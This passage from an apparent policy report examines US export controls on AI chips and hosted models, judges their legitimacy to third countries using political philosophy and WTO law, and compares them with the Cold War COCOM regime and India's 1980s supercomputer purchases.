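The administration was already preparing a gentler approach. An executive order of June 2, ten days before the letter, directed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it imposed no licensing requirement. On June 26 another American developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing new models to a small group of partners first.

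Officials previewed the framework to the industry on August 4. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that it exempted open-weight models but that officials were considering including them. It applies to closed "state-of-the-art" models, a term Tech Brew found unclear. A commentary in Tech Policy Press describes the overall result as a de facto licensing regime, in which US authorities decide which models the public may use and which are restricted to approved users.

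Early review could make sudden withdrawals rarer but cannot rule them out. It would give officials a chance to find serious flaws before anyone abroad depended on a model. Anthropic says it worked with the US government and others for weeks before Fable's launch, testing the safeguards for thousands of hours in total, but the letter still came days after the launch.

### Owned and revocable access

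Suppose a Brazilian bank owns a few hundred H100s and runs an open-weight model on them. If BIS stopped all further shipments, the bank could not expand and would eventually have trouble replacing worn-out chips, but its systems would not immediately stop working. A Brazilian bank that used Fable over the internet would have lost access to the model on the evening of June 12.

Hosting Fable in a São Paulo data centre would not have protected the second bank, because Anthropic would still have had to obey the order. The bank would have been safe only if it had held the weights itself, which is one reason open-weight models appeal to countries that want a hedge against such orders.

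Revocable access has a security advantage. Anthropic was able to withdraw Fable, tighten its safeguards and bring it back in less than three weeks, whereas nobody can recall weights that strangers have copied. A supplier that can withdraw a model may also be willing to offer it to more countries. But the buyer has to keep trusting the supplier's judgement for as long as it relies on the model. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny GPS service in a crisis, and that was enough to make even its European allies pay for their own system.

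### Whether tiers still matter

For chips, a country's tier still makes a large difference, but the June letter did not distinguish between tiers. It treated Ireland and Yemen alike, although the Diffusion Rule had made Ireland a favoured partner and left Yemen in the middle tier. Even the first exemptions went to American employers rather than allied countries. A French engineer could go back to using Mythos 5 if they worked for an exempted American utility, but not if they did the same job for a French one.

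Close allies may fare better the next time users abroad lose access to a model. The G7 leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" outside the United States, which could be countries or companies, access to advanced models. This would bring back tiers for models. Brazil, India and Kenya joined some of the summit's discussions, but only as guests. In June, however, allied status brought no obvious benefit. Macron could press France's case at the summit, but French and Malaysian users regained access to Fable 5 at the same time.

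## What would make one state's control legitimate to another

A government whose companies lose access to chips or models can object that the supplier broke international law, that the control will not work, or that it is unfair. It can also object that the control is illegitimate, which is a separate objection, although people often confuse it with the other three.

### Legitimacy, law, success and justice

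A rule is legitimate to a country if people there have good reason to accept it beyond avoiding the penalties for breaking it. A lawful rule can fail this test. In 2016, two years after it annexed Crimea, Russia stopped much Ukrainian freight from crossing its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. A World Trade Organization panel upheld the restrictions in 2019 because Russia imposed them during an emergency in its relations with Ukraine, and the panel considered it irrelevant who had caused the emergency. A Ukrainian exporter could accept the panel's reading of the treaty and still see no reason to respect Russia's restrictions.

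Effective rules can also lack legitimacy. The June 2026 directive cut off foreign users within hours, but its speed did not justify it to users who were given no notice or reasons.

A control can be legitimate without being just. If the middle-tier countries had negotiated the AI Diffusion Rule's national cap themselves and could reopen it every year, India and Iceland would still have had the same limit on chips, which is hard to defend as fair. But India would have had a reason to respect the cap while it argued for a better one.

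### The right to rule

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane developed a standard that can be adapted to export controls. They define legitimacy as the right to rule and distinguish it from reputation, since most governments could wrongly believe that an institution has this right.

The right to rule has two parts. The people who run the institution must be morally justified in making rules and trying to secure compliance. Those subject to the rules must also have moral reasons to comply, or at least not to interfere, that do not depend on approving of each rule. For example, a chess player who enters a tournament has such a reason to accept the referee's decisions, even bad ones.

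Buchanan and Keohane deliberately set a standard for legitimacy that is less demanding than justice. Countries disagree about what justice requires, and any progress towards it requires working institutions. If everyone withheld support until an institution was fully just, few institutions would be left to improve.

They had multilateral bodies in mind, such as the WTO and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), whose major actions need the consent of states. BIS is an agency of one government, so applying their standard to it is a stretch. However, BIS does issue rules to companies in other countries and penalize those that disobey, which is what they mean by ruling. They also wanted their standard to correct democracies' tendency to neglect the interests of foreigners, which is at least as strong in a national agency.

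Buchanan and Keohane argue that consent matters but cannot confer legitimacy alone. Some governments abuse their citizens and so have no standing to consent for them. Weak democracies have the standing but may lack a real choice, because staying out of a body like the WTO would harm them greatly. Buchanan and Keohane therefore presume that an institution is illegitimate if it lacks the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights, and they set other conditions too. US chip controls do badly on consent, because Brazil and Indonesia are democracies and neither agreed to the licence requirement that BIS imposed in November 2026.

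The next three conditions concern what the institution does. First, it must not persist in violating basic human rights, such as the rights to physical security and subsistence. Chip controls meet this condition fairly easily, because access to advanced chips is not a basic human right. Second, it must provide benefits that no feasible alternative would provide much better. For people in Malaysia, the main benefit would be a lower risk that someone uses advanced AI to attack them or causes a serious accident with it. Whether the controls lower that risk is an empirical question.

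The last of these conditions is integrity, which requires an institution's conduct to roughly match its professed aims and procedures. Buchanan and Keohane cite research by Randall Stone showing that in the 1990s the IMF relaxed enforcement for borrowers with rich and powerful patrons. BIS's treatment of the United Arab Emirates raises a similar doubt. BIS justifies its chip controls on national security grounds, yet its reasons for upgrading the Emirates included Emirati investments in the United States, which do not make chips harder to divert.

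Outsiders will often be unable to check these things themselves. Buchanan and Keohane compare them to a used-car buyer whose seller will not let a mechanic inspect the car, and who can reasonably assume the worst. An institution that wants the benefit of the doubt has to justify its main policies in public, release the information critics need, and be open to revising its own terms of accountability. Being accountable to somebody is not enough. In their example, the World Bank has long answered to its biggest donors, which does little for the people its decisions affect.

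BIS answers to the president, Congress and the American courts. It offers some public justification for its rules, but it did not publish the evidence that would let Malaysia or Brazil dispute its place on the November 2026 list, and it put that rule into force before hearing comments. BIS could publish such evidence and hear comments first without giving up its power to refuse a sale.

### Living at another state's discretion

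Indian companies can generally import advanced chips without a licence, but only until a Commerce Secretary adds India to the list. If no Secretary ever does, then on most views of freedom India has lost none, because nobody has interfered with it.

The philosopher Philip Pettit, who belongs to the republican tradition, disagrees with such views. That tradition, which is unrelated to the American party, understands freedom as having no master. One actor dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at will and the other has no control over how it uses that power. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give a harsh order, but the slave still has to keep him in a good mood, because everything the slave enjoys depends on it. An Indian data-centre company that turns down a lawful Chinese customer in case Washington disapproves is in a milder version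 of this position.

Republican theorists generally accept power that is subject to checks. A judge can send people to prison without dominating them if the law fixes the grounds, a higher court hears appeals and citizens can change the law. Competition can also help, because a buyer who can easily go elsewhere does not depend on any one seller's goodwill. BIS operates under some checks of this kind, but Americans control most of them.

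Pettit thinks that only representative states, those that speak for their people, can claim freedom from domination by other states. On this view, India and Brazil could object to the controls as domination, but the Emirates, a federation of monarchies, could not. Gädeke (2016) rejects this restriction in *The Domination of States*, arguing that whoever dominates a state also dominates its people in their basic power to constitute a political order, even if their present government does not represent them. This seems right for chip controls, because an Emirati engineer who loses access to computing has no more say in US policy than an Indian one, and has less say at home.

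A more serious difficulty is that domination between states is widespread. The United States can hurt most small countries in dozens of ways, so it would be odd to single out chips. The complaint is strongest where the good is important, few others sell it and the supplier can withdraw it quickly. Advanced chips meet the first two conditions. Hosted models can be withdrawn especially quickly, as the June directive showed. A defender of the controls can also deny that refusing to sell is interference.

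### The supplier's right to refuse

That reply belongs to a simple argument, which in its strongest form has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A state may refuse to sell what others could use against it.
2. Refusing to sell something is not coercion.
3. Therefore, outsiders have no complaint.

It is hard to deny that, in ordinary cases, a state may refuse to sell its goods to another. France does not need Brazil's permission to refuse to sell it missiles. The case is less clear for chips because they have many civilian uses, but a state may also worry about goods that could help an enemy's army indirectly. It may even refuse an innocent buyer who is likely to lose control of the goods. If chips sent to a certain country often end up with the Chinese military, the United States can decline to send more, even if that country's government means well.

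However, much of US export control goes beyond declining to sell. Under the foreign direct product rule, a Swiss company may need an American licence to sell a chip that it designed and had made in Taiwan, which lets the United States stop someone else's sale. Its best defence is that the Taiwanese factory uses American technology and that a seller can attach conditions to its tools. This argument has some force if the factory knew the conditions when it bought the tools, but less if the United States added them later. In either case, the final customer never agreed to them. Re-export rules are also harder to defend when they change after a sale. A company in Dubai, for example, may find that a resale it had counted on when it bought the chips now requires a licence.

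The right to refuse dangerous sales does not extend to protecting a commercial lead. A state may have good reasons to want that lead, but wanting to stay ahead is different from fearing an attack. If a control serves both aims, this right justifies only as much of the control as the danger warrants.

The second premise depends on what happens to the buyer. A threat normally makes people worse off than they would otherwise have been, while a refusal leaves them where they were. An American refusal would be an inconvenience if ten countries sold comparable chips, but when nearly all the best chips fall under American rules, it largely decides whether a country gets any. That alone does not make a refusal coercive, since someone who invents something nobody else can make is not obliged to sell it. But the United States also uses its rules to limit what Dutch, Taiwanese and other foreign companies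 may sell, so it can hardly describe the result as the natural state of the market.

The November 2026 rule's warning of import restrictions is a threat in the ordinary sense, because it goes beyond withholding chips. A Malaysian furniture maker could lose sales in the United States over a chip-smuggling case. Such coercion might be justified if a government were openly helping smugglers, but the supplier would need to show that the accusation was true and the penalty proportionate. Its right to refuse a sale would not establish either.

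A supplier that encourages dependence by persuading a customer to give up its alternatives takes on some responsibility for what happens next, such as a duty to give notice. G42 removed its Huawei equipment to get Nvidia chips. If BIS refused to renew G42's approval and it lapsed in April 2027, the company would have no supplier, at least for a while, rather than the one it had before the deal.

The argument therefore works best for a refusal to ship American chips directly to a buyer that has other options and was not promised any chips. Even then, its conclusion is too strong. A shopkeeper who may close the shop at any time can still wrong a customer by refusing to serve them while serving everyone else in the queue. And if a refusal makes the world more dangerous, people in other countries can object to that danger even if nobody coerced them.

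### What trade law permits

Tiered export controls appear to breach two obligations in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty whose rules are now part of WTO law. Article I, the most-favoured-nation rule, requires a member that grants an advantage to goods bound for one country to grant it to similar goods bound for every other member, and this covers export formalities. Article XI forbids most export restrictions other than duties, including those imposed through licences. A rule that lets a chip go freely to Ireland but requires a licence for Malaysia appears to breach both articles.

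No trade panel has ever decided whether Article I of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade allows a state to require licences for exports to some countries and not to others. According to *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe, 2026), governments have avoided the question since 1949, when Czechoslovakia complained that the United States was doing this. The United States replied that Article I did not require identical formalities where security was at stake. The chairman told members to decide the case on the treaty's exceptions instead, and Czechoslovakia lost 17 to 1, with only its own vote in favour.

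The precedents on Article XI are more helpful to a challenger. A 1988 panel found that Japan had restricted trade by taking up to three months to license some semiconductor exports, and a later panel held that discretionary import licensing is inherently a restriction. The United States could answer that the drafters were thinking of licences that allocate a quota. Jaffe finds the case law contradictory and expects a panel to focus on the national security exception.

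That exception, Article XXI, allows a member to take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests." The action must concern nuclear materials, concern arms or goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment, or be taken in time of war or another emergency in international relations. The United States has long maintained that each member judges for itself whether the exception applies.

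The panel on Russia's transit restrictions was the first to rule on this. *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) reproduces its reasoning at length. Russia argued that the panel had no jurisdiction once a member had invoked the exception. The United States, as a third party, accepted that the panel had jurisdiction but argued that there were no legal criteria for judging the matter. The panel rejected both positions. It read the words "which it considers" as giving a member discretion over what is necessary, but held that whether an emergency exists is a question of fact for the panel.

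The panel found that a WTO member can largely define its own security interests, but must do so in good faith, and that the measure must be at least a plausible way of protecting them. The further the situation is from armed conflict, the more precisely the member has to explain those interests. Russia met this undemanding test because the UN General Assembly had already recognised the situation as involving armed conflict. The drafting history supported the panel's reading, since an American delegate had warned in 1947 that too wide an exception would let countries pass off commercial measures as security measures. The WTO's members adopted the panel's report on April 26, 2019.

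Panels have since been stricter. In December 2022 the United States lost cases over its steel and aluminium tariffs and over a labelling rule for goods from Hong Kong, because the panels saw no emergency grave enough to justify them. Jaffe suggests that the United States would do better to defend its chip controls under the clause about supplying a military establishment, and points to reports that Chinese military bodies have obtained Nvidia chips despite the controls. Jaffe considers the legality of the controls on China a close call.

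To justify controls on third countries, the United States would have to argue that chips sent to a country like Malaysia might indirectly supply the Chinese military, which is plausible if many of them are diverted. A Malaysian lawyer could ask why the rule exempts American companies operating in Malaysia. The reason may be that they are easier to supervise, but the exemption also gives them an advantage over local competitors, so other countries would question whether the United States was acting in good faith.

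China was the first to test the law. According to the US Trade Representative's office (USTR), it requested WTO consultations on December 12, 2022, over the controls on chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. One of its arguments directly concerns third countries. Kanth (2022) reports in *China initiates dispute at WTO over US sanctions in CHIPS Act* that China said the foreign direct product rules impose American policy on other WTO members and trespass on their sovereign rights. China had its own reasons for making this argument, but a Brazilian official could make it too.

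The United States agreed to consultations, but when the American ambassador to the WTO, Pagán (2023), accepted Taiwan's request to join them, the ambassador repeated that WTO dispute settlement could neither review nor resolve issues of national security. The case had still not reached a panel when Jaffe's article appeared, more than three years after the complaint. A victory might not have achieved much for China. The WTO's Appellate Body was not functioning when China complained, and a former member quoted by Kanth wrote that its absence would let the United States escape trade sanctions over the steel ruling.

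China also took the issue to the United Nations, where in December 2021 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on international cooperation in the peaceful uses of technology. The resolution expressed concern about undue restrictions on exports to developing countries and urged states not to maintain restrictions that conflict with their existing obligations. The United States and most of its allies voted against it. The resolution is not binding and does not define which restrictions are undue, so it gives a country like Indonesia no right to buy chips. But its support among developing countries shows that the grievance extends well beyond China.

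### Three complaints

A third country can therefore make three complaints. Each needs different evidence, and a supplier could answer one without answering the others.

The **no voice** complaint is that the supplier enforces a rule on people in another country who had no effective way to contest it before it took effect and have no effective way to get it reviewed afterwards. This complaint can apply even to a good rule. It grows stronger as the rule reaches further into that country's own affairs. Brazil can expect little say over whether Nvidia ships a chip from California, but much more over whether a Brazilian data centre may rent computing to a customer in São Paulo.

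A country that complains of **unequal treatment** must show that the supplier treats it worse than another country, or its companies worse than their competitors, and that no difference relevant to the control's stated purpose justifies this. Showing different treatment is not enough, because the risk of diversion may be higher in one place than another. But if BIS withholds the evidence of that risk, a listed country cannot tell whether its complaint is valid. Having a say in the rules does not guarantee equal treatment either. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's members chose to join, but the treaty is highly unequal because it permits nuclear weapons to five states and forbids them to the rest.

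The complaint of **harm to common safety** is that the controls make AI more dangerous for everyone, including the supplier's own citizens. It depends on a chain of four steps:

1. Access becomes uncertain. Governments and companies outside the bloc come to doubt that they can keep buying chips or using models on acceptable terms.
2. States build or switch. Because of that doubt, they develop their own technology or turn to another supplier.
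3. Their paths diverge. They end up with different chips, models and technical standards, and share less information about failures.
4. Divergent paths are less safe. The separate systems cause more accidents or misuse than there would have been if the countries had stayed connected.

In *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, a study for an Indian think tank, Goswami reviews nuclear, space, defence and computing controls and concludes that their main effect may be to split technology markets and speed up alternatives. She compares a denial regime to a private club, which becomes unstable once outsiders can form a rival one. But she also finds that denial can work when several suppliers act together and the target has neither the skills to adapt nor another partner. The study is mostly about countries that suppliers set out to deny, whereas third countries can still buy many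 chips, so doubt about future supply may have a weaker effect than an outright refusal.

The complaint is harder to establish than it sounds because all four steps have to hold. If each step has an 80 percent chance of holding given the earlier ones, the whole chain has only about a 41 percent chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Each step also has to be compared with what would have happened without the control. India might have built up its chip industry anyway, for jobs or prestige, in which case the control did not cause the divergence. Even a control that pushes some countries onto less safe paths may prevent more harm than it causes if it keeps dangerous systems away from people who would misuse them.

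## COCOM and the countries that were never members

For most of the Cold War, the United States and its allies controlled technology exports through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), which they set up in 1949 and ran from Paris until March 1994. Any member could block a change to the shared lists. Austria, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland never joined and had no such power, yet they largely enforced the controls. Their experience is a good test of the complaint that export controls give outsiders no voice.

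### How the committee worked

COCOM had no founding treaty. By 1990 it had 17 members: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* describes it as an exclusive, informal organisation that largely hid its work from the public.

The members kept one list of munitions, one of nuclear items and one of dual-use industrial goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The members reviewed all three lists every four years, according to *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering. Every decision, including which countries to embargo, required consensus, which meant that no member objected.

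A company that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc applied to its own government. Suppose a French firm had an order for computers from a Polish hospital. The French government could approve the weaker machines on the list by itself. For the most powerful ones it had to ask the committee for an exception, and a single objection could stop the sale.

Members were responsible for enforcing the controls through their own laws and customs services. COCOM had a staff of 32 and could not punish anyone. It was also largely an American project. The National Academies' *Panel Foreign Fact-Finding Mission Reports*, based on visits in 1990, include an estimate that the United States may have been behind 99 percent of additions to the lists.

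COCOM's consensus rule made its control lists hard to shorten. One government could keep a control in place even if all the others thought it useless, and French officials said they did not see how COCOM could really change under that rule. British officials still wanted to keep it because they thought it was the only way to treat members' exporters equally. The National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* (1987) proposed letting members remove items without unanimity, because governments that no longer believed in a control might enforce it carelessly.

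Even COCOM's members had not joined entirely freely. A US law of the early 1950s threatened to cut off economic aid to any country that would not help control strategic exports to the Soviet Union (Wallerstein and Snyder, 1991, *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy*). Western Europe was still rebuilding after the war and needed that aid.

### How the neutral countries came to comply

COCOM members worried that their goods would reach the Soviet bloc through countries outside the committee. In the 1980s a COCOM subcommittee sorted about 20 of these countries into six groups, based on their relationship to COCOM and the quality of their export controls. Austria, Ireland, Sweden and Switzerland were in a group of neutral countries with some controls. Singapore, Malaysia and India were in another group, which did not share COCOM's objectives and had few or no controls. BIS used similar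 tests in 2025 when it chose the 18 partners for the AI Diffusion Rule.

Washington's main leverage over the neutral countries was their need for American technology. In 1976 a Pentagon task force recommended selling them only what the United States would also sell to the Soviet Union. The proposal had little effect at first, according to *The Northern Front in the Technological Cold War* (Jensen-Eriksen, 2019). But the political scientist Michael Mastanduno, whom Jensen-Eriksen cites, considered the task force's report one of the most influential documents on US export policy in the following decade.

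In 1982, Sweden began checking companies that imported sensitive American computers, with a follow-up visit every year. Swedish officials and companies disliked the American re-export rules but said they would keep complying. The Soviet Union criticised Sweden for "catering" to Washington.

Austria could not politically accept COCOM's lists as a whole, because that would have compromised its neutrality. At the end of 1984, it adopted a system that applied to each imported product whatever restrictions the country of origin had imposed. An American computer in Vienna therefore remained subject to American re-export rules. Austrian officials told visitors from the National Academies in 1986 that they did not share the American view of export controls but respected the right of the United States to decide what its security required.

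Switzerland had a similar rule for imported goods. Its government processed 20,000 licence requests in 1989 and sent copies of licences to supplier countries that asked for them.

Finland had the most to lose on both sides. It shared a long border with the Soviet Union and in 1981 was the fifth-largest Western exporter of high technology to it. Finnish companies needed official permission to export to the Soviet Union, and the central bank controlled the payments. The official purpose of this system was to balance trade and protect Finnish jobs, but officials could also use it to quietly block the resale of embargoed goods. Even so, the Finnish security police believed in 1979 that substantial amounts of embargoed technology were still passing through the country.

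The Finns said they cooperated with the embargo because the West would otherwise retaliate. Jensen-Eriksen finds that they also wanted closer ties with the West, to depend less on the Soviet Union. Fear of retaliation does not make a control legitimate, but the desire for closer ties gave Finland its own reason to accept the embargo. The cooperation was so discreet that Finnish voters had little chance to say whether they agreed.

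The neutral countries mostly agreed to control goods that came from COCOM countries, but in most cases did not extend these controls to their own products. This suggests that they accepted a seller's right to attach conditions to its goods but rejected a wider claim to govern their trade.

Some neutral countries complied with American re-export rules better than COCOM's members did. Most members refused to help enforce these rules because they considered them an intrusion on their sovereignty. For the 1987 study, the National Academies examined re-export applications from three major COCOM countries and found that 87 to 98 percent came from affiliates of American companies. Independent foreign firms seemed either not to know the rules or not to take them seriously. Switzerland was one of the few exceptions, because Swiss law required firms to follow the rules.

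### What cooperation earned

COCOM's members wanted outsiders to do five things:

- issue documents certifying where imports would go and confirming that they had arrived;
- control the re-export of listed goods from COCOM countries;
- control exports of their own equivalent products;
- cooperate with checks on buyers before and after shipment;
- help to enforce the rules, including in free-trade zones.

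In return, section 5(k) of the US Export Administration Act offered cooperating countries easier licensing, similar to what COCOM members received. American officials treated the benefits as bargaining tools and promised to grant them in stages, as a country made progress on the five points. By December 1990 Switzerland and Finland each had eight of the nine benefits, Austria had four, Sweden three and Singapore two.

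One of these benefits let exporters ship controlled goods to government agencies in the cooperating country without individual licences. Another committed US officials to decide most applications within 15 days, or 30 if they asked for an extension. Only four of the nine benefits were valuable, according to the 1991 study. Singapore and Sweden had none of those four.

None of the benefits included a vote on the lists. The same law provided that the United States would lift most controls on exports to countries it certified as having good enough control systems of their own. By the end of 1990 it had not certified any country, even within COCOM. Similarly, no country ever obtained the higher chip cap that the Diffusion Rule offered to cooperative governments.

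Countries that refused to cooperate faced no real penalty from COCOM as a whole, because most members rarely restricted dual-use exports to countries outside the embargo. The United States was stricter. From 1985 the Defense Department reviewed applications to export certain products to 15 Western countries that it regarded as possible points of diversion. Europeans resented that this list singled out some of their countries. Malaysia and Brazil could make the same complaint about the November 2026 list.

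### The pipeline dispute

In December 1981 Poland's communist government imposed martial law. The Reagan administration held the Soviet Union partly responsible and restricted exports of oil and gas equipment to it. The Soviet Union was then building a pipeline to carry gas to Western Europe, and several European companies had contracts to help build it. In June 1982 Washington extended the restrictions to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that used American technology.

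Britain and France responded with blocking measures, which forbade companies on their territory to obey the American order. The French subsidiary of Dresser Industries, an American equipment maker, then had to disobey either the French or the American government. President Reagan lifted the restrictions in November 1982.

COCOM had never agreed to these restrictions, although Washington had proposed adding oil and gas equipment to COCOM's list. Britain and France stayed in COCOM and kept enforcing the controls they had accepted there. They were therefore objecting to a rule that another government had imposed on their companies. Both governments also had contracts to protect, so the dispute cannot show how far they would have gone on principle alone.

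The damage lasted well beyond 1982. According to Wallerstein and Snyder, the other leading members became deeply suspicious of American motives, and no other country later agreed to adopt American-style re-export licensing. In 1986, many companies described to the visitors efforts to replace American components. One British firm was using a computer to list its American parts so that it could look for other suppliers. Purchases may have changed less than these accounts suggest, since a German industry leader said in 1990 that few German firms had deliberately avoided American parts.

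Congress responded to the dispute with a 1985 law that generally exempted existing contracts from new export controls the president imposed for foreign policy reasons. This addressed one of the Europeans' more reasonable complaints, that Washington had changed the rules after they had signed.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

In late 1983 and early 1984 the Soviet Union obtained several high-precision milling machines from Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company. The Norwegian firm Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk supplied the machines' controls. According to chapter 4 of the National Academies' 1991 study, the Soviet navy used the machines to mass-produce quieter propellers, which made its submarines much harder for the United States to track.

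The sale became public in 1987. Members of Congress smashed Toshiba products with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and Japanese television showed the scene repeatedly. In 1988 Congress passed a law that barred companies convicted of such sales from the American market for two to five years. Japan also tightened its controls.

Japan and Norway had agreed to the controls that these companies broke, so neither country could say, as the Europeans had in 1982, that the United States had imposed the rule on it. They had a better case against the new penalty, which the United States had written alone. For a small machine-tool exporter, two years without American customers could be worse than anything a court at home would impose.

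The case also shows that membership was a poor predictor of diversion risk. Both companies were from member countries, and the 1991 study called their sale perhaps the most damaging illegal sale of the 1980s.

### How well it worked

COCOM aimed to delay the Soviet bloc's military use of Western technology. Some of the best evidence of its effect comes from the Farewell papers, Soviet documents that a double agent gave to French intelligence. They showed that about 70 percent of the Western items that Soviet agencies targeted and acquired were subject to export controls. A high share is to be expected from agencies that specialised in obtaining forbidden goods, so it does not show that the controls failed. The Soviet Union met only about a third of its requirements each year, and intelligence sources estimated that it paid at least twice the market price for goods it bought illegally. The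 controls evidently made Western technology slower and more expensive to obtain.

The United States also kept its lead. In 1990 it was ahead in 15 of 20 militarily important areas of technology, up from 13 in 1986, and the Soviet Union was generally five to ten years behind. COCOM may have contributed to this, but Soviet industry also had trouble using the technology it did obtain.

Attempts to estimate the benefits in dollars were not very convincing. A 1985 study for the Pentagon examined 79 refused exports and estimated that approving them would have cost the United States and its NATO allies $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion in extra defence spending over 13 years. It did not check whether the Soviet Union could have obtained the technology elsewhere. An estimate for the 1987 study put the annual cost of export controls to the American economy at $9.3 billion, nearly two-thirds of it in lost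 trade with other Western countries. This estimate compared American controls with a system in which every COCOM member had the same rules, so much of the cost came from the United States being stricter than its allies.

By 1990 most successful Soviet acquisitions came through diversion and legal purchases in third countries. The 1991 study found that many of these countries had weak customs services and low penalties, while resale was very profitable. Some also did not see the Soviet Union as a threat. Pressure worked better on the European neutrals, which had more capable administrations and, in Finland's case at least, their own reasons to stay close to the West. Having a voice in COCOM cannot explain the difference, because the neutrals had no seat either.

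### The end of COCOM and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The collapse of the Soviet bloc removed COCOM's main purpose. Members were also losing control of supply. In May 1991 they decided to stop controlling industrial goods that were widely available from non-members. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, reports that members found outside suppliers could offer computers rated at up to 26 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). Two years later an executive at the American company Sun Microsystems complained that the company was losing sales to Taiwanese and Korean manufacturers outside COCOM.

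COCOM closed on March 31, 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996. The new group included Russia as well as Austria, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland, and India joined in 2017. Its members still set common control lists by consensus, but each decides for itself what to export. If one member approves a sale that another has recently refused, it is supposed to inform the others, but they cannot stop the sale.

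Wassenaar gave more countries a say in the control lists than COCOM had, but removed the veto over individual exports. It also names no target countries. A government that wants to prevent another member's sale has to use persuasion or pressure, though the United States can also apply its own re-export rules.

### Whether members' consent helped outsiders

COCOM's members had a say in its controls, though an imperfect one. They could contest a rule before it took effect and argue over individual cases afterwards. The 1987 study found that the Western allies had no major quarrel over the principle of denying the Soviet Union important military technology, though they often disagreed about the details. Many Europeans suspected the United States of using the system to help its own companies. The study's panel looked for evidence that Washington was abusing the exceptions process in this way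 and found none, but secrecy must have made the suspicion hard to dispel.

Although neutral countries had no part in COCOM's process, it gave them some protection. Austria had no right to be heard, and no member was obliged to speak for it. But each member had a veto, so the lists had to be acceptable to governments that wanted to sell to the East, which probably kept them shorter than Washington would have liked. Some members were also reluctant to press third countries for formal agreements because they disliked the reach of the American re-export demands.

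They had also partly chosen to stay outside. Swiss officials said neutrality prevented their country from joining COCOM, so a Swiss complaint about having no seat would have been fairly weak. India and Malaysia had more reason to complain, since COCOM had classed them as countries with few or no controls and offered them no seat. India negotiated a separate understanding with Washington in 1984.

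On balance, the veto and the shared lists made COCOM more legitimate mainly to its members. Finland and Austria had other reasons to cooperate, such as their need for Western trade and their respect for a seller's conditions. Those reasons would have been much the same if the United States had written the lists alone.

### How far the comparison goes

Today's chip rules resemble COCOM's in how they treat outsiders. The United States still sorts countries by their politics and export controls, rewards governments that adopt American conditions, and claims authority over goods after they have been sold. The United Arab Emirates gained better access in 2026 partly through export controls that Washington approved of, much as Switzerland had in the 1980s.

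COCOM was mainly an embargo on the Soviet bloc. A Malaysian university in 1986 might have waited months for an American licence, but COCOM set no quota on how many computers Malaysia could have. The Diffusion Rule set national limits on chips for third countries, and the November 2026 rule requires licences for chips that Malaysian companies want to use at home. Since these controls restrict what third countries can build for themselves, they need a stronger justification than a rule against resale to an enemy.

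Buyers also had more alternatives in the 1980s. A European manufacturer that disliked American re-export rules could look for Japanese components. Today, replacing the American parts in an AI chip may not free it from American controls, because the foreign direct product rule can cover a chip with no American parts.

The largest difference is that American allies have also lost their veto. Any COCOM member, such as Denmark, could block the addition of a country to the embargo, whereas the US Commerce Secretary can add a country to the chip list after consulting one colleague in Washington.

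## India's purchases of American supercomputers, 1984 to 1993

India was not a member of COCOM, so it bargained directly with Washington when it wanted one of the most powerful computers of the 1980s. The United States approved a sale in 1987, and Cray Research, the leading American manufacturer, delivered the computer. This sale is missing from the popular version of the story, in which the United States refused to sell and India built its own. A second sale fell through in December 1992, when India withdrew after a two-year dispute in Washington over the conditions.

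### The 1984 understanding

India and the United States concluded a memorandum of understanding on technology transfer in November 1984. A minister told the Rajya Sabha (1985), the upper house of India's parliament, that the memorandum would cover everything on the US control lists for munitions and for commercial goods, along with the related technical data. The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, dates the signing to December and says India first gave an assurance about nuclear use.

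The understanding made sales possible but did not guarantee any. By December 1985 Washington had licensed a data system for an Indian frigate and agreed to supply engines for the Light Combat Aircraft, a fighter India was developing. The minister who reported this to the Rajya Sabha (1985) denied that India planned to buy supercomputers for military logistics. Washington approved a computer for weather forecasting more than a year after it agreed to supply the engines.

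India wanted the computer mainly to predict the monsoon, on which most of its farming depends. A supercomputer could turn data from satellites and ground stations into a 10-day forecast in five hours, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. Weaker machines took more than 150 hours, so over six of the ten days would have passed before the forecast was ready.

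American officials worried about other uses of a supercomputer, which could help to design nuclear weapons and break codes. India had exploded a nuclear device that it called peaceful on May 18, 1974. The test surprised the United States, as Burr recounts in *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974*. The CIA's *India's Nuclear Procurement Strategy* (1982) described how India got around international controls by buying sensitive technology on grey markets. Officials also feared that the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier, would gain access to the machine or learn how it worked from software written on it.

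India's only alternative to American suppliers was Japan, which had agreed on a Supercomputer Safeguard Plan with the United States in 1984. Johnston describes the plan as a set of informal guidelines and negotiations. Gary Milhollin, a campaigner against nuclear proliferation, describes a stricter agreement in *Designing the Third World Bomb* (Wisconsin Academy Review, 1990). He writes that the two countries had promised not to sell supercomputers to developing countries that rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as India did. If he is right, the United States made an exception for India within three years of the agreement.

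### Bargaining over who would watch the machine

The talks stalled for about a year over safeguards. Washington wanted Americans to operate the computer and to be able to inspect it without warning. India replied that this would infringe its sovereignty. In December 1986 negotiators in New Delhi reached a tentative agreement. Outsiders widely believed that the Americans had given up both demands, but could not check because the text was secret. Sources close to the talks told Reuters that both sides had conceded more than their instructions allowed and had gone home to consult their governments.

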